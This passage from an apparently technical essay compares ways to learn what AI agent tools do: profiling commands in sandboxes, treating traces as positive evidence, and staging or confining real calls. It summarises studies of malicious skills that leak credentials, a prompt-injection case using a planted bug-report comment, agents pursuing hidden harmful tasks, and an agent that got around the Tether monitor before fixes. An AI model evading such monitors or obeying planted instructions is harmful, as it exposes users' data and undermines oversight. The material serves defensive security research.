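A description like this is more informative than a single class for the whole command. `rm` belongs with the irreversible changes, but `rm -f old.log` is harmless if the file doesn't exist. A client that could check the path would know which row applied and could hold only the calls that would delete something. Test runs can also correct hand-written rules. Under SaSh's rules, `rm -f` fails when the file is missing, as plain `rm` does, but in an actual run it succeeds.

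### How accurate the specifications are

Caruca's developers compared its output with specifications that people had written for four existing systems. Two find bugs in shell scripts and two speed scripts up. One of the systems that speed scripts up is PaSh (Vasilakis, Kallas and colleagues, 2020), which splits a script's work into parts that can run at the same time. Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of the 60 commands. When the developers replaced PaSh's specifications with Caruca's, PaSh's benchmark scripts gave identical output.

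The exception was `git`, the version-control program. Most `git` commands are useful only in a folder with a populated `.git` directory, which stores the project's history in a particular format. Caruca's simple files and directories never form one. Caruca's developers also excluded `hdfs`, which manages files spread over many machines, because its filesystem differs too much from Caruca's model. Agent tools often act on structured state of this kind, such as a repository, a mailbox or a customer database. Without a realistic example of that state, a profiler would mostly record how such tools fail.

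The hand-written specifications were not a perfect standard either. PaSh's specifications list `grep`, which finds matching lines, as a command that handles each line separately, but `grep -c` counts matches across the whole input. Caruca's developers therefore compared specifications for PaSh only on the invocations in PaSh's benchmark scripts. Caruca also described thousands of invocations that the hand-written specifications did not cover, and the score of 59 out of 60 is not direct evidence about those.

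Profiling took less than an hour for 80 of the 120 commands with combinations of up to four flags, and less than a day for 96. With at most two flags, 103 commands would finish within an hour, and all would finish within a day except the image converter `convert`, which is projected to take 99 hours. The developers stopped profiling each command after five hours and projected the longer times from partial runs. A day of computing is reasonable for a description that thousands of people could use, and more machines would shorten it because the runs are independent.

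### When one run can stand for many

No tester can try every file name or search term, so a profile has to let one run stand for others like it. Suppose that every pair of arguments and starting state that a tool could meet belongs to one of *m* kinds. Suppose also that any two pairs of the same kind have the same side effects, apart from the names of the files involved. Then one run of each kind is enough, and, again apart from names,

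Observed(t) = Reach(t)

Test runs normally give only a lower bound on a tool's side effects, but here they give an exact answer. This is the best argument for profiling in advance, though its strength depends on how well the kinds are chosen.

Caruca's developers checked how many of 666,468 invocations from the GitHub scripts matched one of its test runs. They report that 97.78% matched, but only about 10% were identical to a test run. For the other matches, the developers treated certain differences as unimportant.

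| Differences ignored, cumulatively | Invocations matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66,882 | 10% |
| Equivalent flags, paths and integers | 122,816 | 18% |
| Text strings | 632,780 | 95% |
| Number of arguments | 651,733 | 97.78% |

Ignoring the difference between paths is often reasonable, as long as they point to the same kind of object. For example, `rm` deletes `plan.md` the same way it deletes `ideas.md`. Ignoring differences between strings accounts for most of the increase and is harder to justify. The command `xargs` runs whatever command is named in its arguments, so you can't use a run in which it prints a word to predict one in which it deletes a folder. The developers accept that strings are not interchangeable for such commands. When they ignored differences between strings only for commands that print or filter text, such as `echo` and `grep`, they found 236,048 matches,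 or 35%.

A tool's behaviour can also depend on the number of arguments. Caruca's developers say their system would not discover, for example, that an imaginary `rm` writes an extra file when it receives exactly five paths. That would be odd in `rm`, but batch limits and special cases for large requests are ordinary in business software.

Strings are a bigger problem for agent tools. A database tool may have a single text field for a query, and the text determines whether the call reads a table or deletes it. A tester could parse queries to sort them into kinds, but that takes knowledge of databases that a general profiler wouldn't have. Email addresses are easier, because two valid addresses usually lead to the same sort of effect, though an address inside the company and one outside it may belong in different consequence classes.

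The scripts are also an imperfect guide to what agents do. Ten commands account for almost 86% of the invocations, so the overall match can be high even if the match is poor for rarely used commands. People wrote most of those calls for ordinary jobs. A confused agent, or one following instructions planted by an attacker, may well send arguments that hardly ever appear in published scripts. Statistical bounds on unseen effects have the same problem, because they depend on test calls resembling real ones.

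### Turning effects into consequence classes

Caruca labels some commands "side-effectful", a term from PaSh, where Vasilakis and colleagues sort commands by how hard they are to run in parallel. The label is therefore not meant as a warning. The side-effectful class is the hardest to run in parallel and contains 58.6% of the GNU Coreutils, a standard collection of Unix commands. It includes `cp`, but also `whoami`, which only prints the current user's name. `whoami` has no input stream for PaSh to divide between several copies, so running it in parallel gains nothing.

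The Caruca paper changes the rule so that a command has side effects if it writes to a path that its arguments do not name. `cp` writes to the destination the user gave, so the paper classes it as "pure" and counts PaSh's label as an error. The rule makes sense for running commands in parallel, because a scheduler that knows which files a command reads and writes can keep other commands away from them. But it would be a serious mistake to use it for approving commands, since `cp` can overwrite the only copy of a document. Taken literally, the rule would also clear `rm notes.txt`, because its argument names the file it deletes, although the paper gives `rm` as an example of a side-effectful command.

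The file preconditions and postconditions are a much better basis for a consequence class. For `cp`, they distinguish creating a file at an empty destination from replacing the contents of an existing file. An operator could treat the first as reversible and hold the second unless there is a backup. The operator would still have to specify whether a backup exists, because sandbox runs don't include that information.

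File effects cover only part of the five classes. Caruca has no postcondition for code execution or for data sent outside, so a command that reads a file and uploads it would look like one that only reads it. A profiler for agent tools would also have to record network traffic and new processes, and it would need rules for interpreting them.

### What an advocate would need to show for agent tools

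*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) is the closest attempt so far. It uses language models to infer what each of 100 tools requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The models are given anything from the tool's name alone to its documentation and records of its runs. These records contain the state of the task before and after each tool call, but no system calls. The inferred information is used to show an agent only the tool it needs next.

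When the best model tested wrote contracts from documentation alone, the contracts led to the right next tool in 84.1% of 283 steps. With records of runs as well, the figure rose to 100%. Part of the improvement came from a calendar search whose documentation mentions a list of events. The next tool needed an event's identifier, and the runs showed that the search supplies one. This supports the idea that running a tool can reveal effects its documentation leaves unclear.

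Risk was harder to infer. On average, the models gave the right risk label 63% of the time from a tool's name and 67% from its schema or documentation. Babu and Iyer give no separate figure for labels inferred from runs, which is the figure most relevant to the case for profiling. The tools were synthetic, with simulated execution and mostly successful runs, so none of them could fail in unexpected ways or do lasting damage. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the labels, because risk depends on the user's intentions, on permissions and on the organisation's policy.

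The case for profiling agent tools first requires a profiler that varies more of the starting state than files. Caruca varies arguments, files and input text, but not environment variables, so it could discover that `archive_notes` deletes the originals but not that the tool uploads the archive when `SYNC_TOKEN` is set. For tools that use remote services, a profiler would also have to vary the contents of the test accounts. Caruca isolates a command's files, users and processes, but its developers do not mention isolating the network. A profiler that isolated only files, users and processes could send a real message every time it ran an email tool.

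The number of runs could become a problem as well. Commands like `rm` finish quickly, and resetting the files takes almost no time. But if each call to a remote service took one second, a tool with as many configurations as `rm` would need about 101 days of continuous calls. An advocate of profiling would have to show that far fewer runs are enough, which again means finding groups of calls that have the same effects.

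A convincing test would use real MCP tools. People who know the code would assign each tool's consequence classes, and the profiler would assign its own without seeing theirs. The testers would then take calls that weren't used in the profiling from agents' logs, run them in a sandbox, and check whether the descriptions predicted the effects. They should report separately how often a profile put a call in too low a class, because a profile that is right 98% of the time is of little use for approval if most of its errors are deletions labelled harmless.

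Such a test would still cover only tools written in good faith. Caruca assumes each command is correct and takes its observed behavior as its specification. That assumption is reasonable for standard Unix commands, which millions of people have used for decades, but much harder to justify for a new server from an unknown developer.

An easier alternative to profiling is to ask the tool's developer what the tool does. Kovalenko and Redchych declare each tool's effect and its "footprint", a pattern for what the tool reads and writes. The declaration takes a few lines per tool. If the developer is honest and careful, it may well be more accurate than anything a profiler could infer. Test runs could then check the declaration, which is easier than writing a description from nothing because a single write outside the declared footprint would prove it wrong.

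## The case for treating traces as positive evidence only

Test runs can disprove a developer's declaration, but they can't prove it. The second view of tracing turns this asymmetry into a rule. Anything a tool does in the sandbox can raise its consequence class, and nothing it fails to do there can lower it. If L is the tool's current class, its class after a set of test runs is

L′ = max(L, class of Observed(t))

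An operator who prefers not to rank the classes can add each observed label to the tool's set and never remove one.

Suppose an operator labels `archive_notes` as making reversible changes, based on its description. A tester then plants a fake `SYNC_TOKEN`, and the trace shows an upload. The tool now belongs with those that send data outside, and stays there even if a hundred later runs without the token upload nothing. If nobody had thought of the token, a profiler such as Caruca would have described the tool from those hundred runs alone.

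This rule is less demanding than profiling because the tester doesn't have to claim anything about how much behaviour the runs covered. But a false event does lasting damage, because its absence from later runs doesn't count as evidence against it. The tester therefore has to be able to withdraw any event that turns out to belong to another process.

In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much these precautions reduce false alarms. Their system gives an agent the same task with and without a skill, from the same starting state. It reports an effect only if the effect was completed, appeared only with the skill, and has an explanation in the skill's files. On two benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless skills, it wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. That figure rose to 10% without the comparison run and to 34% without the check for completed effects.

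One of the skills tested in *SkillSentry*, Mission Control, is advertised as a read-only monitoring dashboard. When given a shared log directory, the skill's setup script made it writable by every user of the machine. A language model simulates the test environment in *SkillSentry*, so this is less direct evidence than a system call trace from a real machine. But one such event is enough to move a tool out of the read-only class, regardless of its description.

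### How SandScope detects a leak

SandScope, the system presented in *MCP-SandboxScan*, looks for data that a tool passes into the model's context. Tan and colleagues focus mainly on legitimate tools that an attacker misuses. For example, a comment planted in a bug report might lead an agent to call a tool that reads an access token and returns it "for debugging".

SandScope plants its canaries, fills in arguments from the schema and calls the tool. It then collects the text the model would see, including prompts, message fields and text values in structured results, and searches it for each canary. It searches for pieces of each canary as well as the whole value, since logs often show only the last few characters of a key. It also removes separators and decodes three simple encodings. For every match, the report gives the source of the data, the place where it appeared and the matching text,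 so a person can check the finding.

A match is strong evidence that data flowed, because a unique value is very unlikely to turn up by chance. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that none did, since a tool that encrypts, compresses or summarises the data will leave nothing to match. Tan and colleagues call SandScope a "positive-evidence detector" and warn that finding no match does not prove that no data flowed.

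Even a true match may be harmless. One server received an invented repository name containing a canary, failed to find the repository, and repeated the name in its error message. Another server, however, returned a canary from one of its own environment variables, where a real installation might keep a password.

In a controlled test of 30 small programs in four programming languages, SandScope flagged 16 of the 18 it should have flagged and none of the 12 harmless ones, so all its alarms were correct and two of its 14 negative results were wrong. Both missed programs imitated malware contacting its controller, and neither printed anything that SandScope recognises as an attempt to connect. But the sample is small. A detector that wrongly flags 22% of harmless programs would still flag none of the 12 about one time in twenty.

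### Silent results from real servers

Tan and colleagues then took 100 popular MCP repositories from GitHub and identified 91 that SandScope could try to run. It completed scans of 35 of them. Of the others, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start or complete the protocol's opening exchange, and six failed or timed out during a tool call. SandScope completed scans of 28 of the 42 dedicated MCP servers, but only seven of the 49 repositories that mostly held examples, libraries or partial integrations.

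The 56 failures give no information about what those servers do. If an operator took "no side effects found" to mean "harmless", most of the servers they cleared would be ones that had failed to run.

A second pass called more tools on the 35 servers that had completed the first. It ran 33 of them successfully and found canaries in the results from 12. Tan and colleagues compared those 33 servers' network use with what their tool names, descriptions and schemas suggested. They counted blocked connections and stated intentions to connect as observed use.

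| | Network use observed | No network use observed |
|---|---|---|
| Network use declared | 5 | 14 |
| No network use declared | 4 | 10 |

Of the 19 servers that declared network use, 14 showed none during the runs. If a lack of observed use could lower a label, these 14 would have lost a warning that their own descriptions support. Tan and colleagues treat the servers' network use as a capability that the runs did not exercise, perhaps because they lacked a credential or the right arguments.

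The traces added information about the four servers with undeclared network use. On one, a desktop configuration tool tried to reach an outside host, and the monitor recorded the blocked connections. The label should go up whether the description was incomplete or SandScope's classifier misread it.

SandScope skips tools that look destructive, so it reveals least about the tools whose consequence class matters most. A mail server with the tools `search_mail` and `delete_mail` could get a clean scan result even though `delete_mail` never ran. A tester assigning consequence classes has to record each skipped tool as untested.

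The filter also depends on accurate tool names. `archive_notes` would probably pass it, and because SandScope would give the tool a file instead of a folder, the trace would show a failed call and no deletion.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Much larger studies have applied sandbox runs to skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills from two public registries for malicious ones. They began with static analysis, scanning the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as downloading a script and immediately running it, which left 4,287 candidates.

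They put each candidate in a container with fake credentials, used it three to five times with different inputs, and stopped after 60 seconds. For 762 skills, the recorders picked up at least one warning sign, such as a fake credential leaving the container or a connection to an undocumented address. Two researchers then reviewed the logs and code of all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is about 21% of the flagged skills, yet Liu and colleagues claim a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 99.6%. The appendix shows that this figure comes from a separate set of 300 skills, half malicious and half benign. They drew the malicious half from their own 157 confirmed cases, which the pipeline had already flagged, and the benign half from skills in which the static scan had found nothing. They replaced 12 of the benign skills because the reviewers disagreed on them.

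The set therefore leaves out the hardest cases, the 605 skills that gave a warning sign at runtime but that the reviewers did not confirm as malicious. It measures how well the pipeline separates clearly malicious skills from clearly harmless ones.

The figure also doesn't match the paper's error count. Liu and colleagues split the 300 skills into five parts and report an average of 0.6 false alarms per part. Each part holds about 30 malicious skills, so even if the pipeline caught every one, its precision would be 30/30.6, or 98%.

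An operator who treated every runtime warning as proof of malice would be wrong roughly four times in five. This error rate matters less for assigning consequence classes. Most of the 605 were legitimate tools with powerful functions, such as credential managers and security testing programs. A credential manager that sends a password to its server is sending data outside, and its class should reflect that even though nobody is attacking the user.

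A smaller trial in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) showed the same distinction. Of 25 skills that static analysis had flagged with high confidence, 18 behaved maliciously when run and four gave unclear results. The other three were security tools that legitimately need to read credentials.

The confirmed cases look solid, since the registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. But a single publisher made 85 of them from one template, so they represent far fewer than 157 independent successes.

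Runs without warning signs are harder to interpret. Of the 4,287 candidates, 3,525 showed no warning sign during their 60-second runs. Liu and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and judged that 93.2% contained dormant malicious code, which might activate only on a certain date or on a production machine, for example. If that is right, about 3,850 malicious skills went unconfirmed, about 25 times as many as the runs helped to confirm.

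I would be wary of that estimate, as a reader of the paper has reason to be.

The reviewers judged the triggers from the code and did not see them fire. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of most of the 605 as legitimate tools. Most of the 605 would be over 7% of the 4,130, but legitimate security tools made up only 4.9% of the sample. But even if the true share of dormant code were only a tenth of the estimate, the missed skills would outnumber the confirmed ones by more than two to one.

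Liu and colleagues classified the remaining 94,093 skills as likely benign because these matched none of the 14 patterns in the static scan. Nobody ran these skills except the ones sampled for the benign half of the test set, so the labels for the rest are based only on the scan.

Several of the same researchers used a similar procedure in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). From a sample of 17,022 skills, they first dropped 8,343 whose text and code contained no keyword associated with credentials. They ran 3,156 of the rest, saw a warning sign in 1,427 and confirmed that 520 exposed credentials.

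### Confirmed, refuted or inconclusive

A result of "nothing found" can mean that a tool ran properly and showed nothing suspicious, or that it never ran properly. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. Their static analyser reads a skill's instructions and scripts together and reports findings, such as a way a private key could reach an outside server. For each finding, they write a task that an ordinary user might set and give it to an agent equipped with the skill in a sandbox. Fixed rules then assign one of three verdicts based on the recorded events.

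| Verdict | What it requires | Example: a skill suspected of sending away an SSH key |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The suspect operation runs and the trace shows the predicted harm | The fake key appears in a request to an outside server |
| Refuted | The suspect operation runs under complete monitoring and the harm does not follow | The upload runs, the recorder captures the whole request, and the key is not in it |
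| Inconclusive | The evidence supports neither verdict | The agent never loads the skill, or the recorder cannot read the request |

A trace can rule out a side effect only if the operation ran. Otherwise, the agent may have refused the task, the run may have timed out, or the skill may have been waiting for a condition that the sandbox didn't meet. The monitoring must also be able to detect the side effect. For example, a tester can't conclude from a packet capture of an encrypted upload that the key was absent.

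Even a refutation applies only to one finding, with the arguments and starting state of that run. The same skill may still do harm by another path. The tester also has to choose the suspect operation carefully. In `archive_notes`, every successful run reaches the line that looks for `SYNC_TOKEN`, so a tester who chose that line would wrongly refute the suspicion that the tool uploads notes. If the tester chooses the upload itself, runs without a token never reach it and the verdict is inconclusive.

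Zhao and colleagues use the verdicts only to support a manual review, which confirmed 627 malicious skills. Two publishers account for 88% of these, and a few publishers also dominate in the study by Liu and colleagues. All three large studies ran only a minority of the skills they collected.

| Study | Searched for | Skills collected | Skills run | Skills confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious skills | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 |
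| Chen and colleagues | Exposed credentials | 17,022 | 3,156 (18.5%) | 520 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Malicious skills | 66,157 | 2,473 (3.7%) | 627 |

Other systems draw similar distinctions. Li and colleagues classify a skill as unsafe, as having no verified violation, or as unresolved if a required test could not reach the relevant behaviour. *SkillSpec* (2026), which looks for defects in skills, separates refuted suspicions from skipped tests and failed tests. Standards for confirmation differ more. For example, *MalSkillBench* (2026) accepts either system call evidence or a language model's judgement.

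### Tools that nobody has tested

An operator who follows the rule strictly may have to approve nearly every call, which people tire of. If every new tool starts in the most serious class, the sandbox runs change nothing, because a trace can't raise the tool's class any further and the rule doesn't allow a lack of traces to lower it. Of the 91 repositories that Tan and colleagues tried, 56 never completed a scan and would stay in that class indefinitely.

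There is also a statistical objection. Silence is evidence of harmlessness if the test would probably have exposed any harm. Suppose that a skill is harmful with probability *p* before testing, that the test flags a share *r* of harmful skills, and that it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. After a silent test, the probability that the skill is harmful is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

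Li and colleagues provide figures for *r* and *f*. When their system ran skills without first studying the source code, it caught 8% of the harmful skills in one benchmark, with no false alarms. When it used the code to design its tests and planted the resources those tests needed, it caught 96% and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless skills. For a skill with a 50% chance of being harmful, finding nothing in the unguided runs lowers that probability only to 48%, while finding nothing in the guided tests lowers it to about 4%.

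So it is too strong to claim that a trace showing no side effects is no evidence that the tool lacks them. A defender of the rule can reply that *r* is known here only because someone had already labelled the skills in the benchmark. Nobody knows *r* for a new tool, especially one whose code is unavailable. Most of the improvement also came from reading the code to find out what to test, so an operator who lowers a label after guided tests is relying on that reading at least as much as on the traces that showed no side effects.

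The rule allows a label to start low, or to be lowered, on evidence other than a lack of observed side effects. A source code review could justify this, as could a declaration from a developer the operator trusts. SandScope collects declarations even from servers it can't run, by reading the code that registers their tools. It recovered 1,127 tools from 71 repositories, including 588 from 36 repositories without a completed scan. It labelled 886 of the 1,127 as having at least one security-sensitive capability.

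An operator could let agents call the other 241 freely, hold the rest, and raise the class of any tool whose trace contradicts its label, but the labels are too coarse to use without further sorting. A tool that only reads files counts as sensitive, while the 241 are labeled "unknown or benign utility", so some may be there because the classifier failed to identify what they do. Four of the 14 servers that declared no network use showed signs of it when they ran. A tool keeps its low class because someone believed its description or reviewed its code, and further test runs can only remove tools from that class.

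## The case for checking or confining each real call

The first two views use test runs to judge a tool before an agent calls it. The third view is that operators should observe or restrict each real call. By the time an agent makes a call, its arguments *a* and starting state *s* are known, so the operator needs only E(t, a, s), the side effects of that call, rather than everything the tool could do.

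Staged execution runs the real call but holds back its changes until a person approves them or they satisfy a policy. The alternative, confinement, lets the call take effect immediately, but the operating system blocks anything outside a list of permitted actions.

Checking and confining real calls both apply to a server that already works on the user's machine, whereas a tester often can't get a server to start. When Huang and colleagues tried to start 7,222 local open-source MCP servers, the share that started was 86.3% for Python, 72.7% for Node (JavaScript), 34.2% for C#, 23.5% for Go and 11.9% for Rust.

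### How staged execution works

In staged execution, a tool reads the user's real files, but an overlay filesystem keeps the tool's changes in a temporary layer. After the tool finishes, approving the changes copies them to the real filesystem, and refusing them deletes the layer.

The idea is much older than AI agents. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2003 paper by Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar on isolating untrusted programs. A recent version is `try`, a Linux command that stages the effects of any other command. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the environment it creates a "semisolate" because the isolation is partial. The program sees the user's own files and settings instead of a new container's.

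To use it, the user types `try` before a command. If `archive_notes` were a command, `try` might list these changes and then ask whether to apply them:

```
/home/test/archive/notes.tar.gz (added)
/home/test/notes/plan.md (deleted)
/home/test/notes/ideas.md (deleted)
```

Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a script that a language model writes to clean up the folder containing it. When someone runs the script from certain locations, it fails to find the folder's path and deletes everything the user has permission to delete. The Steam updater had a similar bug. Testing the script from the usual location would miss the bug, but `try` runs it from the user's current location. It reports that `/home` and `/etc` would be deleted, and the user can refuse the changes.

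The user can also accept some changes and reject others, hide folders from the program, or turn off its network access. `try` can store a command's changes without applying them and let the next command run as if they had been applied. An agent could therefore finish several steps before a person reviews the combined result, which would mean fewer approvals.

Lamprou and colleagues report modest overhead in their case studies. They designed `try` for everyday mistakes and accidents, not for malicious programs that know about `try` and attempt to evade it. Reviewing changes also takes attention, since installing a software package can change many files. A person who tires of approving calls will probably tire of reading lists of changes too.

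### How Tether judges a call by its effects

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built for command-line agents, replaces the person with a policy. In their example, an agent may read a confidential inventory, `servers.csv`, and upload a status report to GitHub, but must never upload the inventory.

1. The agent uploads `report.txt`.
2. It copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt`.
3. It uploads `report.txt` again.

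The first and third steps run the same upload command with the same arguments. Only the file's contents have changed, so no fixed class for the command would be right for both steps.

Tether handles this by keeping a label on every file. The labels have an order, Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Let σ(f) be the label of file *f*, and let *T* be the highest label of anything the agent has read so far. In simplified form, the rules are:

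- When the agent reads *f*, *T* becomes max(T, σ(f)).
- When it copies *f* to *g*, σ(g) becomes σ(f).
- It may upload *f* to an outside site only if max(T, σ(f)) = Public.

Step 2 changes the label of `report.txt` from Public to Sensitive, so Tether blocks step 3. Passing the inventory through several temporary files makes no difference, because the label follows each copy. The agent doesn't see a file's contents when it copies the file, so copying doesn't raise *T*, and the agent can still upload an unrelated public file afterwards.

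Tether finds out what a command does by running it in a staged layer, recording its system calls with `strace` and routing its network traffic through a local proxy. It then translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading. System calls don't show what a process does with data between reading and writing, so if a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first. This can cause false alarms, but it stops a process from removing a label by encrypting the data.

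Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. In some runs the agent did only an ordinary task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews each proposed command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Ordinary runs blocked, of 1,590 |
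|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, where the command line doesn't show what the script does. This is good evidence for judging a command by its effects instead of its text.

The perfect score is less impressive because Sistla and colleagues counted only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, which excludes runs that use background processes or databases. Tether can block both entirely, but it can't yet distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. The test also leaves out attacks that depend on meaning, such as malicious code added to a file that the agent may edit. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a person or a language model to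 judge the content.

The policy may also do worse on unfamiliar tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined it in rounds with the help of a language model, checking each version against runs from the benchmarks. Of the 344 attacks, 199 come from a single benchmark with only four harmful tasks.

Of the 74 ordinary runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and seven involved contact with undeclared hosts. An operator might well want to know about both. The other 17 are harder to avoid, because a search through every folder also opens secret files, and Tether can't detect whether the agent used their contents. Even blocking 4.7% of ordinary runs is awkward when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would block about 46 ordinary runs for each attack it stopped.

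Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved seven properties of it. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if the agent starts without any. The proofs take the list of actions as given, so they don't cover mistakes in translating system calls into actions. Testing found several such mistakes, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name. As the researchers fixed these gaps over three versions of Tether, the success rate of an agent told to get around it fell from 40% to zero.

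The paper says that `strace` slowed the experiments and suggests a faster recorder, such as one based on eBPF. It gives no figure for the overhead, so it is still unclear whether people would accept the delay on every call.

### What staging cannot hold back

A file change can wait in a layer for as long as the approver likes. A network request can wait too, but the tool may be unable to continue without the reply. A hypothetical booking tool requests a list of a hotel's free rooms and then reserves one. It can't write the reservation request until it has the list, so the monitor has to release the first request before it can inspect the second.

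Tether's proxy holds each request, checks everything the command has done so far, and then forwards the request or drops it. Tether can't take back a request once the proxy has forwarded it. If the booking tool reserves a room and then tries to overwrite a protected file, Tether can discard the file change, but the reservation remains. A fake reply would let the tool continue without contacting the hotel, but the run would then be another test instead of the real call.

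For tools that work entirely through a remote service, such as email or a shared calendar, the sandbox can stage only the request. Seeing the request can still help because it contains the actual destination and content, which may differ from what one would expect from the arguments. Reading it requires a proxy that can decrypt traffic, and Tether currently decrypts only traffic to the services that the researchers imitated for their tests.

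The policy also has to distinguish requests by what they do. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, point out that reading a social media post and publishing one can involve the same internet domain. A rule that applies to a whole domain can't allow one and block the other.

Refusing a call late in a multi-call task creates a similar problem, because the earlier changes stay in place. Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the calls from one user request as a transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does. For local files, stored layers like those in `try` could do much of this, but a remote service would have to offer its own way to hold or cancel changes.

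### From observed behaviour to an enforced allowlist

Confinement doesn't require anyone to review a call. The operator decides which effects are permitted, for instance by recording them in test runs, and the operating system blocks the rest. Let Allowed(t) be the set of permitted effects. Whatever the confined tool does successfully must belong to this set, so

class of the confined tool ≤ class of Allowed(t)

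Confining each real call sets an upper bound on the tool's side effects, which test runs can't do. The bound holds even if the tests were incomplete, provided the sandbox works and the tool can't get an unconfined process to act for it.

For example, suppose a tester traces `archive_notes` without a `SYNC_TOKEN` and builds an allowlist from that trace. The allowlist would permit no network connections. On a machine with a token, the tool would try to upload the archive and fail, so no data would leave the machine even though the tester had missed the upload.

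*Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) presents Systrace, an early system of this kind. In a training session, Systrace runs a program and adds a rule for each system call that the program's policy doesn't yet cover. The rules include the calls' arguments. For example, a policy for a name server, which looks up internet addresses, lets it listen on port 53 and enter certain folders.

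On later runs, Systrace checks each call before the kernel carries it out. If no rule applies, Systrace either denies the call or pauses the program and asks the user, who can allow the call, deny it, add a rule or stop the program. Provos includes these questions because a training run may not exercise every code path. But they bring back the tiring approvals that operators hoped to avoid. They are also harder to answer than whether an agent should send a particular email, because few people can judge whether a program should open a particular socket.

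Slides from the OpenBSD operating system project describe Systrace as "not easy to use intelligently", and the project never managed to make it mandatory. Systrace's one success was confining the part of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, that runs before a user has logged in. That part has a narrow job, so its normal behaviour is easier to list than a general-purpose tool's.

Linux has a built-in filter called seccomp, which can block any system call that isn't on a list. For the bachelor's thesis *System Call Sandboxing*, Khartskhaev (2024) generated such lists by running four programs under `strace`. The lists were much shorter than those from Callander, a tool that analyses a program's machine code.

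| Program | Calls allowed from test runs | Calls allowed by Callander | Worked with the list from test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello World!" in assembly language | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| "Hello World!" in C | 18 | 42 | Yes |
| `ls`, which lists files | 39 | 77 | Yes |
| Openbox, a window manager | 59 | 149 | Partly |

Openbox couldn't launch applications with its filter on. The recorded session had included launching applications, so the cause may have been firejail, the program that applied the filter, rather than a gap in the test runs.

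Khartskhaev tested each filter on the scenarios that had produced it. The three successes show that a filter can permit recorded behaviour, but not how often it would break something new. The main drawback of confinement is that legitimate behaviour can fail if it wasn't tested. For example, the recorded scenarios for `ls` used nine of its 60 flags, and any of the others might not work under the filter.

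How often that happens depends on how specific the rules are. Khartskhaev's filters list only the names of system calls. For `archive_notes`, such a filter would have to permit `unlinkat`, which would let the tool delete any file that the user can delete. Systrace's rules can include paths, which is safer, but a rule for `plan.md` would stop the tool from archiving next month's notes, so someone has to decide that the rule should cover the whole folder. Profiling requires much the same decision about which calls one test run can represent.

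A blocked call can also leave a job half done. `archive_notes` might delete the original notes and then fail to upload the archive, leaving the user with no remote backup. Running the confined tool in a staged layer would help, because the operator could discard the file changes after the failure.

### Testing a boundary with three runs

Huang and colleagues derive the permitted files from a server's code and documentation instead of from training runs. Their system, MCP-FSD, collects the folder where the server starts, the tool's description and any arguments that contain paths. A language model uses these to draft a list of folders the tool should be able to read or write. MCP-FSD then adds other paths the tool needs, based on the source code.

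The next step is to place a fake credential outside this boundary and a harmless file inside it. MCP-FSD tests the boundary with three runs:

| Run | Sandbox | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Off | The reply contains the fake credential |
| Normal call | On | The call succeeds and the sandbox blocks nothing |
| Attack | On | The reply does not contain the credential |

Running the attack outside the sandbox shows that the flaw is real, because an attack that never worked would also fail inside the sandbox. Running a normal call inside the sandbox shows that the tool still does its job. Without this second test, a sandbox that broke the tool completely would appear to give perfect protection.

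The sandbox lets `git_add` read and write the project folder and read the tool's software libraries. In the attack, `git_add` stages a file from outside the project, and a second tool that displays staged changes returns the file's contents. With the sandbox on, `git_add` can still stage an ordinary project file, but the operating system refuses access to the outside file.

A related flaw in the same server shows why the boundary's location matters. The server's `git_init` tool could turn a folder outside the user's workspace into a Git repository, and later calls could then read files in that folder without leaving the repository. A monitor that checked only whether each call stayed inside its own repository would miss this, but a boundary around the workspace would block the `git_init` call.

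Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 vulnerable instances with the three runs. In 136 of them, the fake credential appeared in the reply to the unsandboxed attack but not in the reply to the sandboxed one. They confirmed the other 14 using different evidence, such as files the tool had written.

The 150 cases confirmed by Huang and colleagues show that a boundary can stop a real attack while leaving at least one ordinary use intact. They don't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that this kind of isolation "reliably enforces" boundaries without disrupting normal use. An instance had to pass all three runs to count as confirmed, so any instance whose boundary broke the normal call or let the attack through was excluded. One successful normal call is also weak evidence about a tool's other uses, and the researchers did not measure how accurate their boundaries were.

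### A separate sandbox for each operation

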